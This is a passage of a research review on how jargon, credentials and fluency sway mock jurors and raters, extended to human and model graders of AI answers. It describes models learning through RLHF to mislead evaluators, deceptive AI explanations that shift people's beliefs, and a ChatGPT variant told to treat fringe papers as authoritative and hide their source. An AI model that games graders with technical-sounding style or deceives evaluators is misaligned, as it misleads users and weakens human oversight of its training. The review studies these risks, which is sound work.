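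*Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that 76% of the students given the fMRI evidence judged the defendant guilty, compared with 47% to 53% of those given other versions. On the usual bell-curve assumption, the difference is about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. Bennett and McLaughlin's average effect for neuroscience was only 0.25, and they found smaller effects on verdicts and persuasion than on satisfaction.

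However, the neuroscience in this trial was relevant, because the prosecution could use it as direct evidence that the defendant was lying. If the students believed that brain scans detect lies better than polygraphs, they had reason to give the scan more weight. Any mistake they made was in overestimating a new technology. They gave the polygraph little or no weight, perhaps because they had heard that it was unreliable.

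Another group read a version in which cross-examination raised doubts about the reliability of fMRI lie detection. They voted guilty about as often as students who read the versions without a scan. So the students seem to have corrected their view of the technology once they heard about its limits, which they probably wouldn't have done if brain science had simply dazzled them.

*Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011) reports a different result from four experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues on brain images as defence evidence. The defence argued that, because of a mental disorder, the defendant lacked the guilty state of mind that the crime requires. Adding brain images to spoken neuroscience testimony did not change verdicts, recommended sentences or judgments of his culpability, even when the researchers combined all four experiments. This agrees with the later failures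 to reproduce the 2008 result for pictures.

The neuroscience itself was better than evidence from clinical psychology at persuading jurors that the disorder had reduced the defendant's control over his actions, but the verdicts didn't differ. The jurors may have reasoned well, since someone with poor self-control can still intend a crime. A lie detection test bears much more directly on guilt, which may be why it affected verdicts in the other experiment.

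### Better ratings and unchanged verdicts

The largest of these studies also found effects on ratings but not on verdicts. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, had 1,853 online participants read a murder trial in which an expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door matched the defendant's. The expert had either a doctorate or a bachelor's degree in molecular biology. In all three experiments, jurors rated the expert with the doctorate as more knowledgeable and credible overall, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but the expert's degree had no significant effect on verdicts.

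This is consistent with Cooper's result, because the theory predicts that credentials matter little when people can follow the argument, and this testimony was clear. Jurors rated their satisfaction with it at about 6 out of 7. They also had summaries of testimony from eleven other witnesses to consider.

In the third experiment, some of the 738 participants read a version that gave the same conclusion and reasons, but less clearly and confidently, with fillers such as "like". They were less satisfied with it than those who read the clear version (5.67 compared with 6.06) and thought the expert less knowledgeable, but the two groups' verdicts didn't differ significantly.

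Jurors who were more satisfied with the expert's explanation were more likely to convict. In the third experiment, each extra point of satisfaction multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 1.44, and the figure was higher in the other two experiments. But the jurors gave their verdicts before they rated the explanation, so those who had already decided to convict may have judged the expert more favorably as a result.

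The experiment can't rule out that satisfaction affects verdicts, though, because the clear version raised satisfaction by only 0.39 points. If each point really multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 1.44, that increase would raise the odds by about 15%, which is too little to detect reliably with 738 people.

### Cross-examination and deliberation

Cooper's first experiment had no cross-examination, and the jurors never discussed the case. Real jurors deliberate, and the side that most of them favour on the first ballot usually wins, so deliberation could magnify the effect of a cue such as an expert's credentials. Suppose six jurors were each as likely to favour the man as the jurors who heard technical testimony in Cooper's experiment. At least four of the six would favour him in about 99% of juries if his expert had impressive credentials, but in only about 60% if the credentials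 were modest. The difference would grow from 29 percentage points for individuals to 39 for juries.

Discussion can also help jurors recognise better evidence. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) adapted Cooper's PCB case for 192 students in 32 juries of six. One expert described a sound study of rats, with a control group and realistic doses. The other expert's study had no control group, used less realistic doses and had not been peer reviewed. The researchers varied which side had the better study.

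All the juries heard lawyers question both experts about their qualifications, their fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker study. The table gives the average credibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, before and after discussions of up to half an hour.

| Cross-examination | Better study, before | Weaker study, before | Better study, after | Weaker study, after |
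|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the experts only | 4.64 | 4.88 | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| Also about the flaws | 4.52 | 4.45 | 5.07 | 3.52 |

Before the discussion, jurors found the two experts about equally credible, even when they had just heard about the flaws. Afterwards, the expert with the better study led by 1.55 points in the juries that had heard about the flaws, but by only 0.40 in the others. Jurors' opinion of the better expert rose, so the discussion didn't just make them more sceptical.

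The effect on verdicts is less clear. Salerno and colleagues scored each juror from 1 (certain of the verdict that the weaker study supported) to 22 (certain of the opposite verdict). Their statistical model suggests that discussion made jurors more accurate only when they had heard about the flaws. But the raw average scores rose by about 1.2 points in both groups, from 16.28 to 17.51 among jurors who had heard about the flaws and from 15.27 to 16.52 among the rest.

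When jurors who already favoured the better study spent more of their comments on the experts' credentials and fees, their jury was more likely to reach the verdict that study supported. These jurors probably persuaded others who hadn't followed the science. A juror who favoured the weaker study could presumably have tried the same thing.

Cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws only some of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Salerno and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found cross-examination ineffective because their jurors didn't deliberate. The kind of flaw may matter too. Anyone can understand that a lie detector is unreliable, and McCabe's students did so without discussion, but seeing why a missing control group matters takes some knowledge of research.

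Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison or lose money because of their verdict, and many are students. Cooper and colleagues note that jurors in long trials are less likely than those in short ones to have a college education or know anything about the subject. People with demanding jobs are often excused, and lawyers can use their challenges to keep anyone with relevant knowledge off the jury.

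## What the studies share and what they predict for graders of AI answers

Participants in these experiments ranged from first-year students to professors, and they judged lectures, abstracts, court testimony and random sentences. Nearly all of them lacked the means to fully check what they were judging. The experimenters usually changed a feature that shouldn't have mattered much, such as a speaker's enthusiasm or a mention of the brain, and recorded whether people rated the whole more highly.

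One of the effects has recently lost support. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported that people prefer explanations with irrelevant facts from a more basic science. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce this in three preregistered online experiments, although some of their materials and procedures were identical to the originals. They suggest that the effect is weaker than psychologists had thought and may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* lists another failed replication, from a student project (p = 0.376). It is weaker evidence, because its participants also did not significantly prefer good explanations to bad ones (p = 0.062), a preference that was particularly strong in the original study.

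| What the experimenters varied | Who judged | What they judged | Did the effect replicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one lively lecture of nonsense by "Dr. Fox") | 55 educators and mental health professionals | The lecturer | High ratings did. Peer and Babad found that most students did not think they had learned |
| Delivery and content of a lecture | Students | Satisfaction, plus a test | Delivery raised ratings repeatedly. Insensitivity to content came and went |
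| Irrelevant neuroscience in a text | Novices, students, experts | Satisfaction | Yes for non-experts, but the effect is small. The extra gain for bad explanations mostly did not |
| Brain images beside an article | Students, online participants | The article's reasoning and conclusions | Mostly not |
| Irrelevant facts from a more basic science | Non-experts | Quality of an explanation | Not in Wilson and colleagues' three experiments |
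| Buzzwords combined at random | Students, online workers | Profundity | Yes |
| Real or scrambled laws of physics | American adults | Truth | Within one team's studies |
| A meaningless equation | People with postgraduate degrees | Quality of research | Eriksson ran one experiment |
| Simpler or harder academic prose | Academics | Quality of research | A larger experiment found the opposite |
| Needlessly long words | Students | The author's intelligence | Within one researcher's experiments, some of them weak |
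| Jargon in circular or complete explanations | Laypeople | Satisfaction, comprehensibility | Yes, in later studies by Cruz and Lombrozo |
| Technical testimony and credentials | 54 mock jurors | A verdict | Partly, in an experiment on highly paid witnesses |

The results that have held up best are fairly modest, such as the finding that lively lecturers get better ratings. More alarming claims, such as the claim that a lively lecture of nonsense convinces people they have learned something, have held up less well.

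### The argument from the experiments to AI training

An argument that technical style will distort AI training needs up to four premises:

1. Some graders cannot check the content of the answers they rate.
2. A technical style raises their ratings.
3. It raises the ratings of bad answers more than those of good ones.
4. Training makes a model produce more of whatever graders rate higher.

If all four are true, training on these ratings will push a model towards technical-sounding answers, especially where its answers are poor.

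Laboratory experiments can't settle whether graders can check the content, because that depends mostly on whom a company hires and what it asks them to do. But the experiments suggest that matching graders to a broad field may not be enough. In the 2019 study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, irrelevant neuroscience appealed even to scientists from other fields. In Väth and colleagues' online experiment, some academics gave high ratings to circular explanations of psychological findings.

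The evidence that a technical style raises ratings is mixed. Neuroscience in a text, a meaningless equation and jargon in a circular explanation all raised ratings, at least among people outside the field. Needlessly long words lowered ratings, and jargon made texts about new technology harder to read. Weisberg and colleagues also found that technical names for parts of the brain raised ratings no more than plain references to the brain did.

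These results make more sense if "technical style" covers two things. A brain region, an equation or an unknown chemical process looks like a cause or a method, so it seems to explain something. A long synonym for an ordinary word only makes the sentence harder to read. An AI answer full of jargon probably contains both, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the jargon would raise or lower its grade.

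The premise that bad answers gain more has the weakest support. Cruz and Lombrozo's readers showed this pattern, but most later neuroscience experiments did not.

The argument doesn't need this premise, because mere leniency towards jargon can lead a grader to choose a bad answer when only that answer uses jargon.

If jargon raised the grades of all answers equally, training would encourage it everywhere. If it raised the grades of bad answers more, training could teach a model to use jargon mainly where its answer was weak, provided that something in the model distinguished weak answers from the rest. Users would find the second habit harder to deal with, because technical terms would then be a sign of a weak answer.

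The last premise describes how the training works, so it needs no support from psychology. The training may even exaggerate a preference for jargon. A reward model can detect jargon from the words alone, but it needs knowledge of chemistry to recognise a wrong mechanism. If the graders' choices depend a little on both jargon and correctness, the reward model may learn the preference for jargon more easily.

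Cruz and Lombrozo raise a similar worry about training data. They suggest that the huge amounts of text used to train language models may reflect the cues people respond to when they read explanations. If models can identify jargon as one of these cues, they "could potentially default to including jargon in explanations". On this account, a model could learn to use jargon before any grader had rated its answers.

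People may want to understand something, while AI models are geared towards explanations that people find engaging. Cruz and Lombrozo regard this mismatch as an example of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to serve human goals. They add that few people would be on guard against it, since the explanations would feel satisfying. They also cite research in which merely expecting an algorithm to provide an explanation made people feel that they understood more. Their own experiments didn't involve AI, so their argument about it is a hypothesis.

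### How a small taste for jargon affects selection

An example with invented numbers shows how a grader's competence and taste for jargon combine. Suppose a grader scores each answer by

score = a × quality + b × jargon + noise,

where a is how strongly the grader responds to real quality, b is how strongly they respond to jargon, and the noise is everything random in their judgment. Quality and jargon both follow bell curves, are unrelated to each other, and are measured in standard deviations. A model writes 16 answers, and training favours the one with the highest score.

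On average, the highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer's expected advantage in quality over an average answer is therefore

1.77 × a / √(a² + b² + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise. Putting b in place of a on top of the fraction gives the advantage in jargon.

| Grader | a | b | s | Gain in quality | Gain in jargon |
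|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.31 |
| Less competent and noisier | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Less competent but no noisier | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average of three noisier graders | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| No competence at all | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |

All of these graders like jargon equally. Selection by the competent grader improves quality five times as much as it increases jargon. When the grader is less competent and noisier, the gain in quality falls by two thirds while the gain in jargon stays about the same, so quality improves only one and a half times as much as jargon increases.

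The example shows that a company's models can become more technical without its graders coming to like jargon more. The questions may instead have become too hard for the graders. This is likely to happen as models improve, because companies then need ratings on harder questions.

The third grader shows that a consistent grader can still be a poor guide to quality. It is less competent than the first but no noisier, and the gain in jargon is nearly twice as large. Quality influences its scores less, and there is no extra noise, so jargon accounts for more of the variation in them.

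Averaging several graders' scores reduces only the random error. In the fourth row, three graders make independent random errors but share the same taste, so averaging their scores raises the gains in quality and jargon by the same proportion, and the ratio between them stays at 1.5. Choosing from more than 16 answers would also leave the ratio unchanged.

The example assumes that jargon and quality are unrelated. A grader's preference for jargon does less harm if better answers contain more of it. With a correlation of 0.5, the second grader's gain in quality would be 0.65 instead of 0.50, and with a correlation of −0.5, it would be 0.34. If training then leads a model to use jargon in all its answers, good and bad, any useful correlation will weaken, much as complex academic prose seems to have become a less useful cue once it was easy to produce.

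How much the 16 answers differ also matters, because the gains are measured in standard deviations. If all 16 are wrong in much the same way, even a large gain in quality amounts to very little. The answers might still differ a good deal in how technical they sound, so on questions a model can't answer, style could decide the choice even for a fairly competent grader.

### Wrong answers that leave nothing out

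None of these experiments used text much like the wrong answer about tert-butyl bromide. Their texts were mostly empty, circular or padded with something irrelevant, whereas a wrong AI answer often describes a specific, complete mechanism that is false.

This is a serious objection, because in Cruz and Lombrozo's study jargon made only incomplete explanations more satisfying. If jargon works by seeming to fill gaps, it should not make a complete answer more satisfying.

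The technical answer in the chemistry example has no obvious gap. By this reasoning, its jargon should not help it and may hurt it, since the plain answer is easier to follow. The grader might still choose the technical answer because its false mechanism sounds plausible. But the jargon would not be the cause in that case, since an equally false mechanism in plain words would work just as well.

The PCB trial also supports the objection. Both experts gave specific, connected accounts, but only one side could be right on the disputed question. The plaintiff won about as often with technical testimony as with plain testimony. Cooper and colleagues had first tested the testimony on 20 other people, who rated the technical version 6.83 out of 10 for persuasiveness and the plain version 6.57, which was not a significant difference. They found the expert about equally credible in both versions.

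Three considerations limit the objection, though.

A grader might judge an answer by how expert its source seems, as well as by how satisfying it is. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon made the source seem more expert even when the explanation was complete. A grader who can't decide which mechanism is right may choose the technical answer because it seems to come from a better chemist, even without finding it more satisfying.

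Cruz and Lombrozo also suspect, but didn't test, that jargon could make up for defects other than circularity, such as weak evidence or an unspecified mechanism. AI answers can easily have such defects without being circular, for example when they include the claim that a drug works "by modulating inflammatory pathways" with no further detail.

None of these experiments varied the jargon in explanations that were complete but false. Cruz and Lombrozo took their topics from earlier research and from sources they considered reliable, so they didn't set out to write false explanations. They point out that readers can judge a complete explanation by its plausibility and detail. Readers might half notice that a false mechanism doesn't make sense. They might trust that suspicion if the explanation were in plain words, but decide that they just hadn't understood if it were in jargon. Jargon would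 then be harmful in the case the objection describes, but this is only a guess.

Given this objection, we can't assume that the findings of these experiments apply to all AI answers. They plausibly apply to answers with something missing, but the experiments provide hardly any evidence either way about answers that are complete but false.

### Other ways in which graders differ

The lecture experiments are the hardest to apply to graders, because a written answer has no voice, face or gestures. The experimenters varied how an actor spoke, and a model's enthusiastic or friendly writing may not have the same effect.

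Because graders are paid, they might be more careful than volunteers in an experiment. Students with a reason to learn judged the Dr. Fox lectures more accurately in Marsh and Ware's reanalysis. But those students stood to gain from understanding the content, while a grader may earn the same for a wrong choice as for a right one. Graders may also be in a hurry. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which time pressure led people to rely on shortcuts instead of examining a message's arguments.

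Some graders can look things up, which participants in these experiments were not asked to do. Jargon could then hurt a wrong answer by prompting graders to check it. Cruz and Lombrozo's readers were more inclined to seek an expert's advice after reading jargon, and a grader with a search engine can seek outside information too. A grader who looks up how tert-butyl bromide reacts with water, rather than the terms in the answer, has a good chance of finding the right mechanism.

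Nearly every AI answer is fluent, so graders can rarely use fluency to tell answers apart. Students in Oppenheimer's study could tell a readable application from one made harder to read with a thesaurus, but graders seldom see such a contrast. Similarly, if every answer were equally technical, jargon would not affect graders' choices, even if they liked it as much as ever.

Weisberg and colleagues worried that asking people to choose between two explanations was somewhat unrealistic, because people rarely have to evaluate several explanations of the same thing. Graders of AI answers routinely do, so the experiments seem more relevant to them. In one experiment from the neuroscience literature, a brain picture raised ratings by half a standard deviation among people who had already seen a version without it. People who saw the picture first rated both versions about the same. If jargon works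 in a similar way, it will influence graders more when they see a plain answer beside it.

### What to look for in graders' choices

Researchers can test for a preference for jargon directly by rewriting AI answers in simpler language, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). The older experiments suggest where such a preference should be strong or weak. To distinguish whether jargon makes graders more lenient or less able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, a test would need both correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, each in a plain and a technical version that make the same claims.

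**Jargon should sway graders more when they choose the better answer than when they choose the correct one.** In the meta-analysis of neuroscience experiments, the effect averaged 0.28 standard deviations on ratings of satisfaction, quality or felt understanding, but only 0.09 on how convinced people were (leaving out eight outlying experiments). In one of the experiments, neuroscience increased people's feeling that they understood a study by 0.94 standard deviations, but made them no more convinced and no worse at detecting the study's flaw.

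To test this prediction fairly, researchers would have to show all graders the same pairs of answers, asking some which answer is better and others which is correct. If one group compared pairs while the other marked single answers true or false, any difference might come from comparing answers rather than from asking about quality. The prediction might also fail for graders who can't judge correctness, because they could answer both questions from their overall impression.

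**Jargon should raise an answer's rating more when the answer skips a step.** This follows from Cruz and Lombrozo's gap-filling account. Someone could explain that tert-butyl bromide turns into an alcohol in water "because it undergoes solvolysis". Solvolysis is a reaction with the solvent, so the explanation adds little beyond the fact that the compound reacts with water, but a grader who doesn't know the word may assume that it names the cause. The word should raise the rating much less if the answer already describes how the bromine leaves and the water attaches. A researcher could test this by removing one step at a time from a full answer and checking whether graders' preference for the technical version grows.

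**Jargon may lower graders' ratings of complete answers.** This effect should appear mainly where technical terms replace plain words, since merely adding jargon did not significantly lower satisfaction with Cruz and Lombrozo's complete explanations. An answer that gives the technical term and then explains it might therefore avoid the lower rating. If graders preferred jargon as strongly in complete answers as in incomplete ones, the gap-filling account could not be the main explanation of their preference. They might instead be choosing the answer whose source seemed more expert.

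**Graders will probably rely more on the source's reputation as answers get harder.** In the PCB trial, credentials made an expert more persuasive only when the testimony was technical. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found the same pattern: people judged an easy message by its content but a complex one by how expert its source seemed. Graders could rely on reputation only if they knew or guessed which model or company had produced an answer, or if the answer cited a prestigious journal or university. To test the prediction, researchers could attribute the same answer to a famous model or an unknown one and make the question progressively harder.

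In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings and colleagues discuss why reputation might backfire. People may expect a better explanation from a prestigious source and mark a poor one down more severely. If so, a famous model's name would raise its grades on answers that graders couldn't follow, but lower them on answers they could see were bad.

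## Experiments on technical-sounding AI answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a paper from June 2025, is the most direct test of a preference for jargon in AI answers. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions that users had asked on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. GPT-4o rewrote each answer with "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon", then rewrote that version in simple, common language.

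People and models compared these two rewritten versions with each other. Rewriting can change more than the vocabulary, so comparing the jargon version with the original answer would have mixed the effect of jargon with the effect of rewriting. In the paper's example, the plain answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight". The technical one starts "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and later mentions "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat in fat cells. The plain answer doesn't include this mechanism, so the two versions don't always make quite the same claims.

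The human graders were 300 people in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. All were fluent in English and had passed Prolific's assessment for AI tasks, but they didn't need to know anything about the topics. Each judged at most three pairs of answers, choosing the better answer or a tie and giving a short reason. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

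People disliked jargon. They preferred the jargon version in 19 of the 91 pairs that produced a majority (20.9%). Four reward models showed almost no preference, choosing the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs.

The reward models' choices also matched people's no better than chance. If the models had picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time, they would have disagreed with the human majority on about 49% of pairs, but they disagreed on more than half.

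The researchers also tested three general-purpose models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Besides jargon, the study covered length, list formatting, flattery and vagueness. In general, the models chose the altered answers more often than people did, especially the vague and flattering ones. They differed most from people on length and vagueness, and less on jargon.

Majority voting makes the graders seem to agree more than they did. The published agreement rate suggests that all three agreed on only about a third of the pairs. If all pairs were alike and nobody chose a tie, a single grader would have picked the jargon version about 30% of the time, rather than the 21% found by majority vote.

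The result with human graders fits the prediction that jargon lowers the ratings of complete answers when it replaces plain words. But most people can follow an answer about the benefits of exercise, and the study didn't vary whether the answers were correct or how much the graders knew. It therefore shows that people dislike unnecessary jargon in answers to ordinary questions, but not how the chemistry grader would judge two mechanisms without being able to tell which is correct.

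### Jargon in the training data

The reward models' indifference may come from their training data. All four were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. The researchers examined 2,500 pairs of answers from it and found that when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* treats these as human choices, but Wang and colleagues point out that people labelled some of Skywork's data sets and language models labelled others. The 54.4% figure may therefore partly reflect the preferences of older models.

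Even if people had made all the choices, they could have disliked jargon and still chosen the technical answer slightly more often than not. The answers in a training pair differ in many ways, and the more technical one may also be more accurate or more detailed. Having GPT-4o rewrite a single answer in two styles removed most of these advantages, and people's dislike of jargon became visible. A reward model that had learned only the overall association between technical language and being chosen would not be expected to score jargon lower. The researchers suggest another explanation, that jargon was more noticeable when little else differed. The amount of jargon probably matters too, since few ordinary answers contain as much as the one about hemodynamic homeostasis.

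To reduce the reward models' preference for jargon, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add it to the worse answer. They trained the models further on 750 of these pairs and 250 ordinary ones. The models then chose the jargon version 25.8 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 39.1), which brought them close to the human rate. They also disagreed with people 17.0 points less often (2.9 to 31.1). Their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

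The study didn't test one risk of this method. In the new pairs, the jargon is always in the worse answer, so a reward model could learn to mark down technical terms even when they suit the question, such as "nucleophile" in an answer to a chemist asking about a reaction.

### Judges that reverse a correct verdict

Most of the pairs in that study had no right answer, so preferring jargon was not exactly a mistake. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, came closer to testing for mistakes. One of the 12 biases in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, is what they call concreteness, a preference for answers with specific details, "including numerical values and complex terminologies".

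Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of answers from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, in which human graders had preferred one answer. A Gemini model removed specific details from the better answer and added them to the worse one. The researchers then counted how often a judge that had chosen correctly before the rewriting chose wrongly afterwards. The table gives the results for some of the 18 judges, with the bias towards length for comparison.

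| Judge | Kind | Correct verdicts reversed, concreteness | Correct verdicts reversed, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | General-purpose model | 1.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose model | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose model | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General-purpose model | 45.5% | 66.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 7.9% | 15.5% |
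| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 18.3% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2% | 31.8% |
| Auto-J-13B | Model trained as a judge | 75.1% | 73.8% |

The judges varied greatly. Misplaced details reversed three quarters of Auto-J's correct verdicts but hardly affected Kimi-K2 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on which length had a much larger effect. The 18.3% rate is for one of the four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The newer Skywork model in the row above had a rate less than half as high, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to more and better training data.

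These rates don't separate the effect of jargon on judges from that of false precision, because the rewriting could add numbers as well as technical terms. In the benchmark's illustration, the rewriting adds decimal places to the wrong answer but no technical vocabulary.

The way the researchers chose the pairs may also make the stronger judges look better than they are. After the rewriting, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair again and kept only those where it still agreed with the human graders. This left 362 of the 500 pairs for concreteness. The filter was meant to remove pairs that had lost the original difference in quality, and it presumably removed some. But it would also have removed any pairs in which the added details misled Gemini, and those are the pairs most likely to mislead another strong model.

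"Correct" here means the judge agreed with the human graders. If the graders had preferred a wrong answer, a judge that rejected it would be scored as incorrect.

### What graders are told about complex language

HelpSteer3 graders choose between two answers. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues publish for them state, "In most cases the complexity rating should have no direct impact on preference ranking." Language complexity comes last of the five criteria, after overall helpfulness, correctness, clarity and length.

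Graders should still mark down needlessly difficult answers, but they should also mark down an answer simple enough for a child if the user asked for one at PhD level. When two answers tie, graders may follow their own taste in complexity, but under another rule they should lean towards the shorter one, which leaves even less room for favouring jargon.

Graders who follow these instructions should penalise needless jargon, much as the Prolific graders did without being told to. But a grader who suspects the harder answer is the correct one should still choose it, since correctness ranks above clarity.

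The guidelines also instruct graders to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. In these fields people often meet jargon they can't check, so the data provide little evidence of how graders would treat it there. JudgeBiasBench draws on the same data and has the same gap.

### People judging flawed answers and reasoning

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on graders' preferences, made evaluators accept more of the model's wrong answers. This supports the worry that models can learn to persuade graders without becoming more accurate. But the experiment measured the combined effect of everything the training changed about the answers, so it can't show whether vocabulary played a part.

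Later studies have looked at which features make people accept flawed answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds of 10, 7 and 6 questions. They rated the answers from 1 to 5 on various criteria in the first two rounds and reported errors in the third. Some questions in the last round were traps about things that didn't exist. Gemini, for instance, described the outcomes of an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that had never taken place, and cited real references on other matters as support.

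The evaluators tended to give higher marks to dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant, and they often valued unrequested details. They also disagreed with each other a good deal. When DeepSeek answered a question about travelling to a meeting, one evaluator gave the answer the lowest score for relevance, another gave it an average score and a third gave it the highest.

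Oliveira and colleagues conclude that people rely more on surface cues as answers become denser, but their evidence is suggestive at best. All three evaluators and the two analysts who interpreted their scores belonged to the research team. Nobody rated the same answer with and without its references, so the study did not separate the cues from the content. It also did not isolate technical language, and an answer can be dense without jargon.

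*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a small experiment with better controls. Its 68 participants, all graduates recruited through Prolific, each read six answers to simple factual questions, along with the model's reasoning. Half of the time, the reasoning contained a deliberate flaw. Some versions also ended with a sentence expressing the model's certainty or uncertainty. Participants accepted or rejected each answer and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

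| What varied | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 |
| Model declares itself certain | 96% | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 3.97 |
| Model declares itself uncertain | 84% | 3.75 |

A single sentence about certainty changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, more than the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning. But acceptance doesn't measure how well these participants spotted errors, because flawed reasoning can accompany a correct answer. In the published example, the answer correctly states that Miami isn't on the West Coast, and the flawed reasoning puts Miami in California before reaching the same conclusion. Someone who knew where Miami is could reject the reasoning and still rightly accept the answer.

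Sun and colleagues avoided specialist topics and did not vary jargon. Their participants could often check the reasoning against what they knew, and several said they did. Others said they relied on the reasoning when they didn't know the subject. These people are more like the chemistry grader, but Sun and colleagues didn't analyse them separately.

### Explanations that support a false verdict

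In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated how true each headline was, from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled it true or false, and they could change their rating. Some participants also saw an explanation for the label, written by GPT-3. About half of the labels were wrong, and the explanations for these supported the wrong verdict.

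| Feedback from the AI | Effect on belief in false headlines | Effect on belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The wrong label had more than twice the effect of the explanation that supported it, though the explanation still mattered. Trust in AI made people more susceptible to wrong labels but did not significantly change the additional effect of an explanation. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection were no less affected, although they tend to be better at resisting pseudo-profound statements.

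Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones. However, they measured persuasion by how far people changed their ratings, so deceptive explanations could score higher even if they were no better as arguments. Someone who already doubts a false headline can change their rating only a little when the AI correctly calls it false, but a lot when the AI calls it true.

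In the most relevant result, Danry and colleagues found that people believed logically invalid explanations less, which weakened the deception. An explanation was invalid if it seemed to support the verdict but didn't, even if every statement in it was true. In a 2024 preprint of the same research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, the estimated effect of an invalid explanation on belief in false headlines was −0.35 (p = 0.02).

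An invalid explanation has a gap between its facts and its conclusion, and readers apparently noticed this gap at least some of the time. Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments suggest that jargon can make such gaps harder to notice. These findings raise the question of whether readers would still notice an invalid explanation full of technical terms.

This experiment did not vary technical language, so it can't show whether such language affects how people judge AI explanations. Most of the news headlines required no specialist knowledge, and the researchers checked that honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, tone, subjectivity or reading level. The researchers' introduction includes a hypothetical example in which an AI blames the climate crisis on vaccine production, citing "lyophilization and chromatography", but no participant read it.

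GPT-3 is also several generations old. Better models probably make fewer logical slips when they argue for a false conclusion, so readers may see fewer signs that the argument is wrong.

### Fluency mistaken for expertise

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation of why people trust AI answers. The sociologist Harry Collins and four colleagues argue that people expect experts to speak fluently about their subject, and often take fluency as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs. Until recently, hardly anyone had used a machine that could talk like a specialist.

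To show how this could mislead people, the researchers made two altered versions of ChatGPT, one for gravitational waves and the other for the fine-structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetic forces. They gave each version ten papers on its subject from viXra, a website for unconventional science. They instructed both to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to reveal where they came from. They didn't retrain the model. Selecting the papers took about ten hours for each subject.

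Two physicists then asked the ordinary and altered versions 11 questions and marked the answers out of ten for correctness. The ordinary version mostly scored 6 to 10, and the altered versions mostly scored 0 to 2. One question was whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant. The ordinary version replied that nobody has explained it yet, while an altered version said yes and offered ten explanations involving such things as sphere packing, knots in spacetime and the golden ratio.

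These answers are technical, detailed and false, a kind that earlier experiments on jargon left out. But Collins and colleagues measured how easily someone can make a chatbot give wrong answers about physics, and didn't show the answers to any lay readers. They write that there is "no reason to think" non-specialists would find them unconvincing, and add that the non-physicists on their own team could not have told the difference without help. That is plausible, but it is the opinion of a few people who already knew which answers were false.

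Showing the same answers to lay readers would not isolate the effect of fluency either, because both versions of ChatGPT were fluent and used physicists' vocabulary. Their answers differed in content and in how much certainty they expressed, and readers might prefer a confident explanation to being told that nobody knows.

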